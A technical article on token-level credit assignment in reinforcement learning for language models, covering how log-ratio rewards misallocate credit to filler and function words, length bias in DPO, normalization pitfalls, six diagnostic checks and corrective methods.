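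### Small amounts over many tokens

Suppose a response has 300 tokens. Three of them decide the outcome and have log-ratios of +1.2 each, 280 are fillers at +0.02 each, and the remaining 17 are at zero. The fillers' log-ratios sum to 5.6 and the decisive tokens' to 3.6, so the fillers get 61% of the credit. A log-ratio of 0.02 is the difference between a probability of 0.50 and one of 0.51, which is easy to miss when looking at tokens one at a time. Another hundred fillers would add 2.0 to the fillers' total, more than the 1.2 that a decisive token contributes.

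Errors that varied at random around zero would do much less damage. If each filler were at +0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability, all 280 would typically add up to about 0.3 in one direction or the other. The errors have to lean one way, and log-ratios do lean one way on text that the scorer itself would write. At any position, the average log-ratio over the scorer's own choices is a KL divergence, which is never negative:

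$$\sum_a \pi_\phi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} \ \ge\ 0.$$

The total therefore grows with length, on average, on such text. With a perfectly trained scorer, the positive average would come only from positions where the choice of token matters. A real scorer has also drifted on filler tokens, and a longer response accumulates more of that drift.

The effect on training depends on how the algorithm uses the credit. PPO sums future rewards, so another 30 tokens of filler add 0.6 to the total, and training favors longer responses. RLSD uses the log-ratio only to scale a verifier's advantage, so padding adds no reward by itself.

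If fillers earn credit in this way, preference training should make responses longer, as two papers report. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on two sets of human preferences. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries, but the trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data. On dialogue, most of that growth came within the first tenth of the first epoch. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports smaller increases on three other datasets, where DPO raised the average length from 59 to 68, 203 to 248 and 100 to 164.

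The log-ratio also favors longer responses when it is used only to rank them. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) used a DPO model's summed log-ratios to pick winning and losing responses for further training, and the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer. With a penalty of 0.023 per unit of length, the average difference was −21. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the bias to the form of DPO's loss. A response's likelihood is a product over its tokens, so pairs with very different lengths influence training most.

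Park and colleagues looked for the cause by testing how well a response's length predicts its summed log-ratio. Length predicted little or nothing for responses in the dataset, but it explained 30–46% of the variance for responses the trained policy had written. They interpret this as the policy exploiting the reward outside its training data. However, the KL inequality implies at least part of this relationship even without exploitation, because the policy that wrote those responses also scored them.

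Park and colleagues also tried a modified loss that accounts for length separately, at a fixed amount per token. On dialogue, 0.01 per token was enough to keep responses much closer to their original length. At the values of $\beta$ they used, that amount corresponds to a log-ratio between 0.02 and 0.2, so very small amounts per token seem to matter. The length growth is consistent with small per-token credits adding up, but it doesn't prove that they do, because Park and colleagues didn't examine the credit of individual tokens and human labelers may simply like longer answers.

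One common fix is to average the log-ratio over the response instead of summing it. *Limite 1B* (2026), a recent model's technical report, does this because the summed difference between two responses partly reflects their lengths. In the 300-token example, the average is 0.031, and adding a hundred more fillers lowers it to 0.028, which removes the incentive to pad. But averaging doesn't fix which tokens get the credit, and the fillers' share rises from 61% to 68%.

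### A change of style

The clearest evidence on style comes from an experiment in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026), which collected 400 solutions to 100 math problems and re-scored each one under two added prompts. One prompt says that a verifier judged the solution correct and calls it brilliant, flawless and elegant. The other says that the verifier judged it incorrect and calls it terrible and incoherent. Every solution gets both prompts, whether it is right or wrong, so the outcome information is deliberately unrelated to the text.

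"The", full stops, commas, "So" and "But" are the five most common tokens with a large upward shift under both prompts. Of the 50 most common upward-shifting tokens under each prompt, 47 are the same. If the log-ratio measured the outcome, the two prompts should move different words, or move the same words in opposite directions.

Raw counts exaggerate the role of very common tokens, so the table divides each token's number of large upward shifts (more than 0.1) by all the occurrences that He and colleagues list for it. They leave out occurrences with shifts between 0.01 and 0.1 in either direction, so the true percentages are lower. The last two columns come from a second test, in which the prompt contained a full reference solution, either correct or incorrect.

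| Token | Told "correct" | Told "incorrect" | Shown a correct solution | Shown an incorrect solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 17% | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| "The" | 11% | 18% | 19% | 18% |
| full stop | 6% | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| comma | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| "1" | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Commas are near the top of the raw list only because there are so many of them. An occurrence of "So" is about seven times as likely to shift upward as a comma, and the digit "1" hardly ever does. The figure for "The" probably understates how often the word shifts upward at the start of a sentence, since the lists also capitalize "Of" and "Is", which suggests that they count "The" and mid-sentence "the" together.

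The two right-hand columns are almost identical, so whether the solution in the prompt is right or wrong makes almost no difference to these totals. Similar totals could still come from different occurrences of the same word. However, He and colleagues found that 91–96% of the tokens that shifted noticeably under both the praise and the criticism moved in the same direction under both. This could not happen with true success and failure distributions, because a token's uninformed probability must lie between its probabilities under the two.

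"Therefore" shifted strongly downward more often than upward, both when the prompt praised the solution (3,566 times against 772) and when it condemned it (6,028 against 793). "But" shifted upward more often than downward in both cases. Training on these shifts would teach the model to write "But" more and "Therefore" less, regardless of the verdict.

"Style" is an imprecise name for the cause, because any text added to a prompt can change how a model opens its sentences, and a paragraph of extravagant praise or abuse is an unusual addition. The experiments by He and colleagues had no control prompt of neutral text, so their data can't separate the effect of the verdict's tone from the effect of adding more text. Complete reference solutions did carry more information about the outcome than verdicts, though most of the noticeable probability changes still didn't reverse direction between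 the correct and the incorrect solution. Across the whole vocabulary, 19–21% of them did, compared with 13–15% between praise and criticism.

The same kinds of words stand out when comparing a trained model with its starting point. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier, using solutions to competition math problems. Training left the next-token distribution nearly unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one algorithm and more than 98% with another. The tokens at the positions that changed included many common function words, along with reasoning terms and pieces of equations. Numerals and operators dominated the positions that barely changed.

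"The" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions, but the great majority of its occurrences had barely changed. So, as with the commas, a list of the most affected words is a poor guide to how a word usually behaves.

Ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions changed far more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes were spread across the entire response. This suggests that scorers made by fine-tuning, such as one of the pairs in TIS-DPO, have more opportunity to pick up style. Razin and colleagues found that log-ratio rewards depend heavily on exact wording, which makes style matter even more for these scorers.

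### Words that go with success on every problem

A common word can also receive credit that the theory fully supports. Suppose a model solves coding problems, and its programs pass 46% of the time when they begin with "import" and 30% of the time otherwise. If it begins half its programs with "import", its overall success rate is 38%, and the word's exact log-ratio is $\log(0.46/0.38) = 0.19$. The word does raise the chance of success, perhaps because programs that use standard libraries contain fewer mistakes. But if the same is true of every problem, this is *input-generic credit*, which is unrelated to whether the program suits the particular problem.

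Exact credit of this kind shrinks as the policy writes the rewarded word more often. Once the policy begins 95% of its programs with "import", its success rate is about 45% and the word's log-ratio is only 0.02. A large log-ratio on a word that the policy nearly always writes is therefore evidence that the signal is not measuring the policy's success rate.

Shen and colleagues' coding example shows input-generic credit in practice. The problem is about binary strings, and the solution uses the wrong algorithm. Credit is nearly uniform across the solution, so "import" gets as much as the choice of algorithm. Shen and colleagues explain that all of these tokens can make the feedback more predictable, although only the choice of algorithm requires reading the problem. To find the generic part, they keep the response and the feedback fixed and put a different problem in the prompt. The credit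 that remains is generic, and their CREDIT method subtracts some of it.

The "import" example is not clear-cut. Shen and colleagues present it as a colored picture without numbers, and they say the values in similar pictures in their appendix are normalized within groups, so readers cannot tell whether "import" earned 0.02 or 2. The informed prompt may also contain a correct program from the same batch, followed by an instruction to solve the problem step by step. If that program begins with "import", the model will assign the token a higher probability because it is copying from the prompt, not because the token correlates with success.

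Swapping the problem cannot distinguish between these two explanations, because the prompt's influence on wording would also remain after the swap. Comparing a prompt for success with a matching prompt for failure would work better, because a style effect that is the same under both prompts cancels, while a real correlation with success remains. Without that comparison, the "import" case shows that credit can be independent of the problem, but not why.

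### Normalization that enlarges noise

Training software often rescales credit so that every response has a similar spread. A standard method subtracts the response's average log-ratio and divides by the standard deviation. This works well in the 300-token example, where each decisive token gets +9.9 and each filler token gets −0.09.

Now suppose the response has no decisive tokens, with 280 fillers at +0.02 and the other 20 tokens at zero. The same procedure gives the fillers +0.27 and the other tokens −3.7. The largest penalties fall on tokens whose probability did not change. The result would be the same if the fillers were at +0.0002, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the original differences.

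Dividing by the average, as MRTPO does, has a similar effect, because the weights can be just as uneven when the feedback changed almost nothing as when it changed a lot. SC-GRPO limits the problem by setting a minimum for the constant in its denominator, but such a minimum needs to be above the noise level, which differs between models and prompts.

Normalization rewards common words only when they already have a slight advantage, like the +0.02 here. Random noise doesn't favor them, however much a method enlarges it, because its effects tend to cancel over many responses. The advantage may come from style or from a correlation that holds on every problem, and it may have been harmless before normalization enlarged it.

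### When misplaced credit does harm

Undeserved credit changes what a model writes only if some other token could have appeared in the same place. Suppose each possible next token $a$ has credit $c_a$, and the algorithm applies that credit only at its own position. Averaged over what the policy might write, the update pushes the raw score of token $v$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\big(c_v-\bar c\big),\qquad \bar c=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,c_a.$$

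If every candidate token at a position gets the same undeserved +0.02, none gains an advantage over the others, so on average the policy's choice at that position does not change. The credit that filler tokens accumulate therefore does harm mainly when the policy chooses between continuing to write and stopping.

If a single token has credit $c$ and the others have none, the push on that token is $c\,p\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability. With credit of +0.3, a token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.003, while "The" at the start of a sentence, with probability 0.30, gets 0.063, about 21 times as much. The push is greatest at $p=0.5$. Very rare tokens also get a small push on average because the policy rarely samples them, even though each update is large. The risk of a wrong reward is highest for words that are common but have plausible alternatives, such as "The", "So" and "But"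 at the start of a sentence.

The cap on positive log-ratios also limits the reward for near-certain tokens. A token with probability 0.99, for example, can have a log-ratio of at most 0.01. Normalization removes this protection when it scales a log-ratio of 0.01 up to the size of a decisive one. Even updates that are harmless for a single token in one place could add up, because a response contains hundreds of near-certain tokens and their updates all change the same model parameters. Many tiny updates in the same direction could still make the model more repetitive.

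Rewarding "The" at the start of a sentence takes probability away from the other words that could go there. If "So" has probability 0.20 and "Wait" has 0.10, "So" loses twice as much as "Wait". The shift affects only style if the model would have continued in much the same way after any of these words, but it lowers accuracy if "Wait" would have led the model to go back and correct an error.

He et al. ran GRPO with the correct answer as added information and replaced the sign of the verifier's advantage with the sign of the log-ratio for tokens with large log-ratios. With log-ratio thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, this reversed the update for only about 1.5%, 3% and 5% of tokens. All three runs collapsed within about 30 updates. The average reward fell from roughly 0.8 to zero, and responses grew to the limit of 20,480 tokens. On all 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model ended up repeating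 a passage that began with "The".

The proposed explanation is a feedback loop. "The" shifts upward more often than downward, so training rewards it more often than it punishes it. The model then writes "The" more often, and repeated text makes further repetition more likely. The policy would not recover because, under the gradient formula, even a penalty hardly changes the probability of "The" once it is near 1.

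The explanation is plausible, but He and colleagues did not test it, for example by leaving "The" out of the sign changes. Discarding the size of the log-ratio may have contributed as much to the problem as following its sign. A log-ratio barely above the threshold received the full advantage, the same as one twenty times larger, which is the most extreme form of normalization. The self-distillation method OPSD also follows the direction of these shifts but takes their size into account. In the same experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, it finished within about two points of the untrained model on every benchmark. OPSD has a target probability for each token, so it stops raising the probability of "The" once the policy reaches that target.

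### Common words that decide the outcome

Some common words deserve a lot of credit, such as "not" or a "Wait" that begins a correction. He and colleagues describe "Wait", "But" and "Therefore" as highly substitutable, but they infer this from lists of words, without testing whether solutions still succeed with other words in their place.

*Sparse but Critical* describes experiments that swapped tokens between a model trained with reinforcement learning and the untrained model. In one, the trained model wrote the solution, but the untrained model chose the next token wherever their predictions differed strongly. On the 2024 AIME, changing an average of 29 tokens per response lowered accuracy from 25.5% to below 8.3%, about the level of the untrained model. In the reverse experiment, the untrained model wrote the solution, and 38 tokens from the trained model raised accuracy from 8.2% to over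 25%. With a more strongly trained model, it took 173 changed tokens to remove a gain of more than 36 points and 280 to produce it.

Most of the untrained model's substitute tokens looked reasonable, and the Qwen team notes that tokens can change the outcome even when they seem interchangeable to a human reader. This supports giving some credit to words like "So". Each word may deserve only a little credit, because accuracy changed by about half a percentage point per swapped token in the experiments with 29 and 38 tokens. The swaps also included reasoning terms and parts of equations, and no run replaced only function words, so the share of the effect due to function words is unknown.

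Training also provides a hint that these words matter. He and colleagues found that reducing the credit of the most prompt-sensitive tokens by up to 20% improved results, but reducing it by up to 50% or 100% made training collapse. They suggest that such tokens keep long reasoning coherent even if they carry little information about the problem.

But important words can also receive the wrong credit. The likelihood of "Wait" fell sharply more often than it rose sharply, both when the prompt called the solution correct (2,041 times against 1,498) and when it called the solution incorrect (3,733 against 1,654). Most of these shifts can't reflect whether "Wait" helps, because their direction depended so little on the verdict. Using them directly as a reward would teach the policy to write "Wait" less often, and it would lose some of the corrections that follow the word.

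## Testing a credit signal before training on it

Developers can find most of these faults before training by examining responses that the policy has already written. They need a few hundred prompts, several responses to each, the verifier's results and the credit of every token. The responses should come from the policy itself, because prompted credit seems less reliable on text from other systems. The fifth of the six checks below takes the most computation because it generates a lot of new text, but it is the only one that compares credit with measured changes in the success rate.

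### 1. Group the credit by token type

Sort the tokens into groups such as function words, punctuation, numbers and reasoning terms. For each group, report the total credit, the mean per token and the rate, which is the share of tokens with credit beyond some threshold, such as 0.1 in either direction. The earlier 300-token response shows why one of these figures is not enough:

| Group | Tokens | Total | Mean | Rate |
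|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 280 | 5.6 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Decisive | 3 | 3.6 | 1.20 | 100% |
| Other | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A large total with a tiny mean and a rate near zero is a bad result because small errors are adding up. A high rate for words like "So" and "The" is also bad, but it usually points to a change of style.

A table of credit by token needs separate columns for positive and negative credit. When He and colleagues told the model that a solution was correct, the likelihood of "So" shifted strongly upward 3,400 times and strongly downward 3,488 times. Averaging these shifts could nearly cancel them, making one of the most prompt-sensitive words look neutral.

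The groups should also reflect each token's function in context. In He and colleagues' data, the full stop is among the most common tokens both for large shifts and for shifts near zero. They explain that it usually ends a sentence when the shift is large and is usually a decimal point when the shift is near zero. Putting both uses in a single punctuation group would hide this difference.

For agents, the most useful division is between reasoning tokens and the actions sent to the environment. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) reports that actions made up less than 16% of the generated tokens, so reasoning can dominate any total simply because it has more tokens. In a box-pushing puzzle, comparing averages instead of totals showed that most of the useful signal came from the actions.

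### 2. Compare good and bad responses to the same prompt

One way to test a credit signal is to measure how much more often each token type appears in good responses than in bad ones, and compare that difference with its average credit. High credit on a word that is about equally common in both is a bad result. The good and bad responses have to come from matching prompts. Otherwise "triangle" could look like a sign of success just because the geometry problems were easy.

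A standard statistic for comparing word frequencies has a confusingly similar name. Corpus linguists call it the *log-likelihood ratio*, and Ted Dunning introduced it for word counts in 1993. It is not the log-ratio used as token credit, which compares two probabilities of one token in one place. Dunning's statistic measures how strong the evidence is that a word's frequency differs between two collections. Its common two-term form is

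$$G^2 = 2\Big(a\ln\frac{a}{E_a} + b\ln\frac{b}{E_b}\Big),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the word's counts in the two collections, and $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the counts we would expect if it were equally frequent in both. Ten times as much text with the same proportions gives ten times the score, so very common words can score highly on small differences.

A better measure of the size of a difference is the log-odds with a prior, which Burt Monroe and colleagues proposed in 2008 for comparing political speeches. It adds imaginary occurrences to both counts, which pulls words with little data toward no difference:

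$$\delta = \log\frac{a+\alpha}{n_a+\alpha_0-a-\alpha} - \log\frac{b+\alpha}{n_b+\alpha_0-b-\alpha}.$$

$n_a$ and $n_b$ are the sizes of the collections, $\alpha$ is the number of occurrences added for this word, and $\alpha_0$ is the total number added across all words. Dividing $\delta$ by its approximate standard error, $\sqrt{1/(a+\alpha)+1/(b+\alpha)}$, gives a z-score.

Suppose there are 100,000 tokens on each side, and we add 10,000 imaginary tokens in proportion to each word's overall frequency:

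| Word | Good | Bad | Rate ratio | $G^2$ | Log-odds with prior | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 5,300 | 4,700 | 1.13 | 36.0 | 0.11 | 6.0 |
| "median" | 20 | 2 | 10 | 17.1 | 1.92 | 3.2 |
| "secant" | 2 | 0 | – | 2.8 | 3.04 | 0.9 |

Dunning's statistic ranks "the" well above "median", even though "the" is only 13% more frequent in good responses and "median" is ten times as frequent. The z-score also ranks "the" first, because it too measures evidence. Log-odds alone would rank "secant" first, based on only two occurrences. Discarding words with a low z-score, for example below 2, and ranking the rest by log-odds works better, and it puts "median" above "the".

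Shuffling the good and bad labels among the responses to each prompt shows how many high z-scores to expect by chance, and it also accounts for words that one response repeats many times. The comparison still gives each word one score across all its uses, so it can miss a particular "not" that determines whether a response is good or bad.

### 3. Replace the prompt with an unrelated one

Repeating Shen and colleagues' prompt swap shows how much of the credit depends on the problem. The swap computes the credit again with a different problem in the prompt. If "import" has a log-ratio of 0.19 with its own problem and averages 0.17 with ten unrelated ones, nearly all of its credit is input-generic. If the name of an algorithm falls from 1.10 to 0.10, most of its credit depends on the problem. The result is bad if most of the total credit remains after the swap.

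Both probabilities in the log-ratio need to use the new prompt. Shen and colleagues derive this full version, but their training method keeps only the informed probability under the unrelated prompt. Their derivation shows that omitting the other probability adds a bonus for responses that are unlikely under other prompts. The bonus suits their goal of suppressing boilerplate, but it would distort a measurement.

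The swap is most informative near the start of a response. After a few hundred tokens, the model can usually infer the problem from the preceding text, so credit can persist even when the prompt changes.

A companion test keeps the prompt and reverses the verdict. He and colleagues measure how much of the resulting change stays the same. Let $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ list the changes in every possible next token's probability when the prompt calls the solution correct and incorrect. Summing over the vocabulary and all positions, the overlap is

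$$1-\frac{\sum|\Delta^+-\Delta^-|}{\sum\big(|\Delta^+|+|\Delta^-|\big)}.$$

The overlap is 0 if the two verdicts push every probability in opposite directions and 1 if they have identical effects. GRPO's updates for opposite rewards would score 0. Across He and colleagues' 400 solutions, the overlap ranged from 0.49 to 0.67 and averaged 0.58, so on average more than half of the training signal would be the same whichever verdict the model received. They report the same conclusions with short prompts that gave only the outcome.

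### 4. Plant a known error

One way to test a credit signal is to change one number or word in a correct response so that it becomes wrong, then check which token receives the most blame. Rafailov and colleagues did this by eye with two planted errors, but repeating the test on a few hundred altered responses gives a hit rate. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plants errors in solutions to grade-school math problems and counts a hit when the position the signal picks out is within one token of the error, or within seven under a looser rule.

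The hit rate should be compared with chance. In a 150-token solution, a window of seven tokens on either side covers 10% of the text, while one token on either side covers 2%. A hit rate of 15% with the wider window would therefore be poor.

A second set of edits should be correct but as surprising as the errors, such as replacing "12" with "a dozen". If these edits attract as much blame as the errors, the signal is detecting surprise rather than error. It is also a bad sign if most of the blame falls on the tokens after the error, though some spread is normal. In an example from the same paper, the reward drops sharply at the first wrong step and stays low on later tokens.

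Planted errors can differ from the mistakes that models make. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) used a majority vote of automatic annotations to locate the first wrong token in real failures, then had people check and correct the result. These labels are better for testing than planted errors, but identifying the first wrong token is a judgment about the text, and the decisive choice may have come earlier. For example, a wrong exponent may result from an earlier miscount of coin tosses.

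A shared benchmark with known decisive tokens would avoid this problem. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, outlines such a benchmark, including tasks with controlled forks. Until one exists, developers can build small versions, such as a puzzle in which the model has to name one of two doors and only one leads to a solution.

### 5. Change a token and continue the response

Stop a response just before a token and make two branches, one with the original token $a$ and one with an alternative $a'$. Let the policy complete each branch $K$ times. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, writes the resulting estimate as

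$$\hat A_t=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R(y_{<t},a,c_k)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K R(y_{<t},a',c'_k),$$

where $c_k$ and $c'_k$ are the continuations and $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

This difference is not quite the token's advantage. Suppose the policy writes $a$ with probability 0.9 and $a'$ with probability 0.1, and the success rates afterwards are 0.70 and 0.30. The difference is 0.40. But the success rate before the token is already 0.66, because the policy usually writes $a$, so the advantage of $a$ is only 0.04 and the ideal log-ratio is $\log(0.70/0.66)=0.06$. As with the "6" in $2^6$, a small log-ratio can be right even when changing the token would make success much less likely. A third set of continuations, starting before the token without forcing a choice, estimates the 0.66, so the measured log-ratio can be compared directly with the ideal one.

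Another preliminary test takes little compute. Ideal token credits add up to the response's reward minus the prompt's success rate before the response begins, as *OPPO* (2026) also notes. The group of responses to a prompt already gives an estimate of that rate. If the total credit for successful responses keeps rising with their length on prompts of equal difficulty, some of the extra credit must be wrong.

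#### How many continuations

The standard error of a success rate $\theta$ estimated from $K$ continuations is $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/K}$. With 256 continuations per branch, it is at most 0.03 for one branch and 0.044 for the difference between two. Detecting a single-token effect of 0.05 at two standard errors could take 800 continuations per branch.

Testing tokens in groups requires far fewer continuations per token than testing them individually. For example, a test could compare 200 high-credit tokens with 200 controls of the same type and with similar surprisal and position. With eight continuations for each branch, each group's average effect has a sampling error of about 0.02. If replacing the high-credit tokens lowers the success rate no more than replacing the controls, the signal has failed the test. *How Much, Then Where* used this kind of matching for its replacement test in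 ALFWorld.

Testing a credit signal on randomly chosen tokens would make a weak signal look good. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) found that most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success. Even a signal that gave every step zero credit would therefore have a small average error.

They checked PPO's value network against ground-truth values estimated from 256 continuations of each step. The network's explained variance, a standard measure of fit, was high at 0.7 to 0.9, but when they sampled five possible next steps from the same point, it picked the best one at close to chance level for most of training. A predictor can fit well overall by learning which problems are easy, whereas credit depends on comparing choices at the same point. The same test can be used on a log-ratio, which would pick the best of five steps 20% of the time by chance.

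Estimates from continuations are also useful for training. Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced PPO's value network with nine continuations per step. Their method reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and two-thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. They gave all the tokens in a step the same advantage to save computation, so the results support using these estimates as ground truth more for steps than for single tokens.

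An alternative that takes less compute is to replace each token in turn with the policy's second choice and complete the response once, always taking the most likely next token. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* labels a token decisive if replacing it makes a correct answer wrong. It then measures recall, the share of decisive tokens that a signal ranks near the top. On 500 responses, ranking tokens by entropy gave much lower recall than ranking them by their influence on the final answer. But one continuation can't show how much the success rate changed, and a token can be labeled decisive because of an unrelated mistake later in the response.

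#### Repeat the measurement

Repeating a measurement exactly can change its result. In Matteson's experiments on grade-school math problems, at positions where the model had a close second choice, repeating identical requests with the same random seeds changed the sign of 9–23% of the estimates. These figures include changes to or from zero and exclude tokens whose estimates were always zero. Ordinary sampling noise would add to this variation.

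Rounding causes the disagreement, because the hardware adds numbers in a different order depending on which other requests it is processing. A tiny difference can change one sampled token and everything after it. Most published methods also restart from the text of a response instead of the model's saved internal state, which raised the disagreement by another 14 to 28 percentage points. Most changes were to or from zero, and at most 6.2% of the estimates reversed completely.

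The errors were consistent with an average of zero, so they do little harm to group averages like the ones above or to training that averages over many tokens. They matter more when someone uses the estimates to select individual tokens. In the main experiment, with four continuations per branch, Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5. Of the tokens selected in either the original run or the restart from text, only 68% were selected in both, compared with 84% for two identical runs. In a test on ten problems, software whose rounding doesn't depend on the other requests removed all the disagreement. Without such software, a developer should run the measurement twice and report how often the results disagree.

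For agents, the test has to restore the environment as well as the saved text, because restoring the conversation does not undo actions such as deleting a file or submitting a form. Zhang proves that when hidden conditions affect the outcome, text, actions and rewards alone may not even determine whether an action helped or hurt.

### 6. Measure how concentrated the credit is

Take the size of each token's credit, ignoring its sign, and divide by the total so that the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. Two measures describe how evenly a response's $T$ tokens share the credit:

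$$G=\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{i=1}^T\sum_{j=1}^T|w_i-w_j|,\qquad \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{T}=\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}.$$

The Gini coefficient and the effective-token ratio both measure how concentrated credit is among tokens. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, is 0 when all tokens have equal credit and close to 1 when very few tokens have nearly all of it. If five tokens in a hundred share all the credit equally, the Gini coefficient is 0.95 and the effective-token ratio is 5%.

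The measures can disagree. In the 300-token response, the effective-token ratio is 6%, which suggests highly concentrated credit, but the Gini coefficient is only 0.42. The ratio responds mainly to the three large credits, while the Gini coefficient also reflects the 280 fillers that share most of the total. The fillers should get zero credit, which would make the ratio 1% and the Gini coefficient 0.99, so high concentration can be correct.

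An effective-token ratio near 100% is bad because the signal is then almost the same as uniform credit. A very low ratio is also bad if the same few words receive the credit on every problem, which the first check would show.

#### Low-rank adapters

Rodney Lafuente-Mercado of Scale AI used both measures in *ARCA*, a May 2026 workshop paper about low-rank adapters (LoRA). These leave the model's original weights frozen and add the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, which saves memory but restricts the changes training can make.

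The argument is that an adapter keeps the policy close to its reference model, so their log-ratios are small everywhere. Training software then normalizes the sizes $\alpha_t$ of these log-ratios within each response:

$$w_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\varepsilon}{\sum_k(\alpha_k+\varepsilon)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two tokens have log-ratios of 0.001 and 0.0001. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, their weights are almost equal, and the credit is close to uniform. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the first token gets ten times the weight of the second because of a difference that may be noise.

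As an alternative, Lafuente-Mercado runs the model with the adapter on and off and uses the size of the change in its final internal representation as the token's weight. He compared this with four other weightings by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition math with GRPO and adapters of the same size. Pass@4 is the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Weighting | Gini | Effective tokens | Greedy accuracy | Pass@4 |
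|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 100% | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| Surprisal | 0.941 | 5.2% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
| Drop in entropy | 0.920 | 7.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Policy-to-reference log-ratio | 0.939 | 5.5% | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| Adapter's internal change | 0.490 | 33.4% | 59.0% | 68.0% |

The log-ratio effectively put its credit on about 5.5% of the tokens, and its greedy accuracy was 5.5 points lower than that of uniform credit. But that gap is 11 of the 200 test problems, and its standard error is about 5 points if we treat the two scores as independent. Lafuente-Mercado used one small model, one random seed and 100 training steps, and presents the numbers as descriptive.

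The table doesn't show that concentration is harmful either, since weighting by the drop in entropy was almost as concentrated as the log-ratio and had the best pass@4. It also doesn't show that adapters caused the concentration, because there was no run without them. Concentrated log-ratios may accurately reflect what training changed, since reinforcement learning can leave most predictions almost unchanged, as the Qwen team found with Qwen2.5-32B.

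The adapter-based weight avoids very small log-ratios, but it measures only how much the adapter changes the model at a token, not whether the change helped. A large internal change may also have little effect on the next word. For now, anyone using adapters should inspect the raw log-ratios before normalizing them and compare their size with the differences between two identical runs.

### Shuffled credit as a control

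If the signal passes these checks, the first training run should include a control that shuffles the credit among the tokens of each response, as in the MRTPO experiments. A comparison with GRPO alone is not enough, because a signal can roughly match GRPO's accuracy even when it credits the wrong tokens. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, training Qwen2.5-7B with random token weights gave an average accuracy of 51.1%, compared with 51.3% for GRPO.

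A misleading signal can do worse than a shuffled one. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that lowers the credit of tokens whose probabilities shift when the prompt changes but the answer stays the same. On five competition benchmarks, this method performed best, shuffled credit came second, and a version based on prompt changes that altered the answer came last. Token probabilities should shift when the answer changes, so that version penalized some tokens for being sensitive to the problem.

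Even a signal that finds important tokens may not improve training. In *How Much, Then Where*, shuffling the token credit lowered success in all three agent environments. But in ALFWorld, where replacing high-credit tokens did the most damage, spreading each action's credit evenly over its tokens worked about as well as the full method, scoring 0.2 points higher. Spreading the credit evenly lowered success by 1.6 points in WebShop, a simulated online store, and by 2.1 points in ScienceWorld, a set of science tasks in text.

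## Correcting the signal

A credit signal that fails one of these checks may still be worth using. Most published fixes adjust the raw signal once before the update, either by subtracting something from each token's credit or by multiplying it by a weight. Each fix targets a particular fault, and several make training worse when applied too strongly.

### Subtracting what any problem would earn

The prompt swap in the third check measures input-generic credit. Shen and colleagues turn that measurement into a correction called CREDIT, which they add to the self-distillation method SDPO. For every token $v$ that could come next, the corrected credit is

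$$R_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}-\frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x'_k,z,y_{<t}).$$

The first term is SDPO's usual log-ratio, with feedback $z$ in the informed prompt. The second term uses $C$ other problems $x'_k$ from the same training batch and keeps the response and feedback unchanged. In the main experiments $C=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$, so the correction needs one extra forward pass per response.

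Log-probabilities are never positive, so subtracting one never lowers a token's credit. The correction works by raising some candidates more than others, and it raises most the ones that are unlikely under the other problem. Training stops changing the policy at a position once every candidate there has the same $R_t$. With one other problem, this happens when

$$\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x',z,y_{<t})^{\lambda}}.$$

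Suppose a coding problem is about swapping digits, and consider three of the tokens that could come next. The last three columns give the right-hand side of this formula, before scaling the probabilities to add up to one:

| Token | Informed, own problem | Informed, other problem | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 |
| "swap" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 3.0 | 30 |
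| a nonsense token | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 1 |

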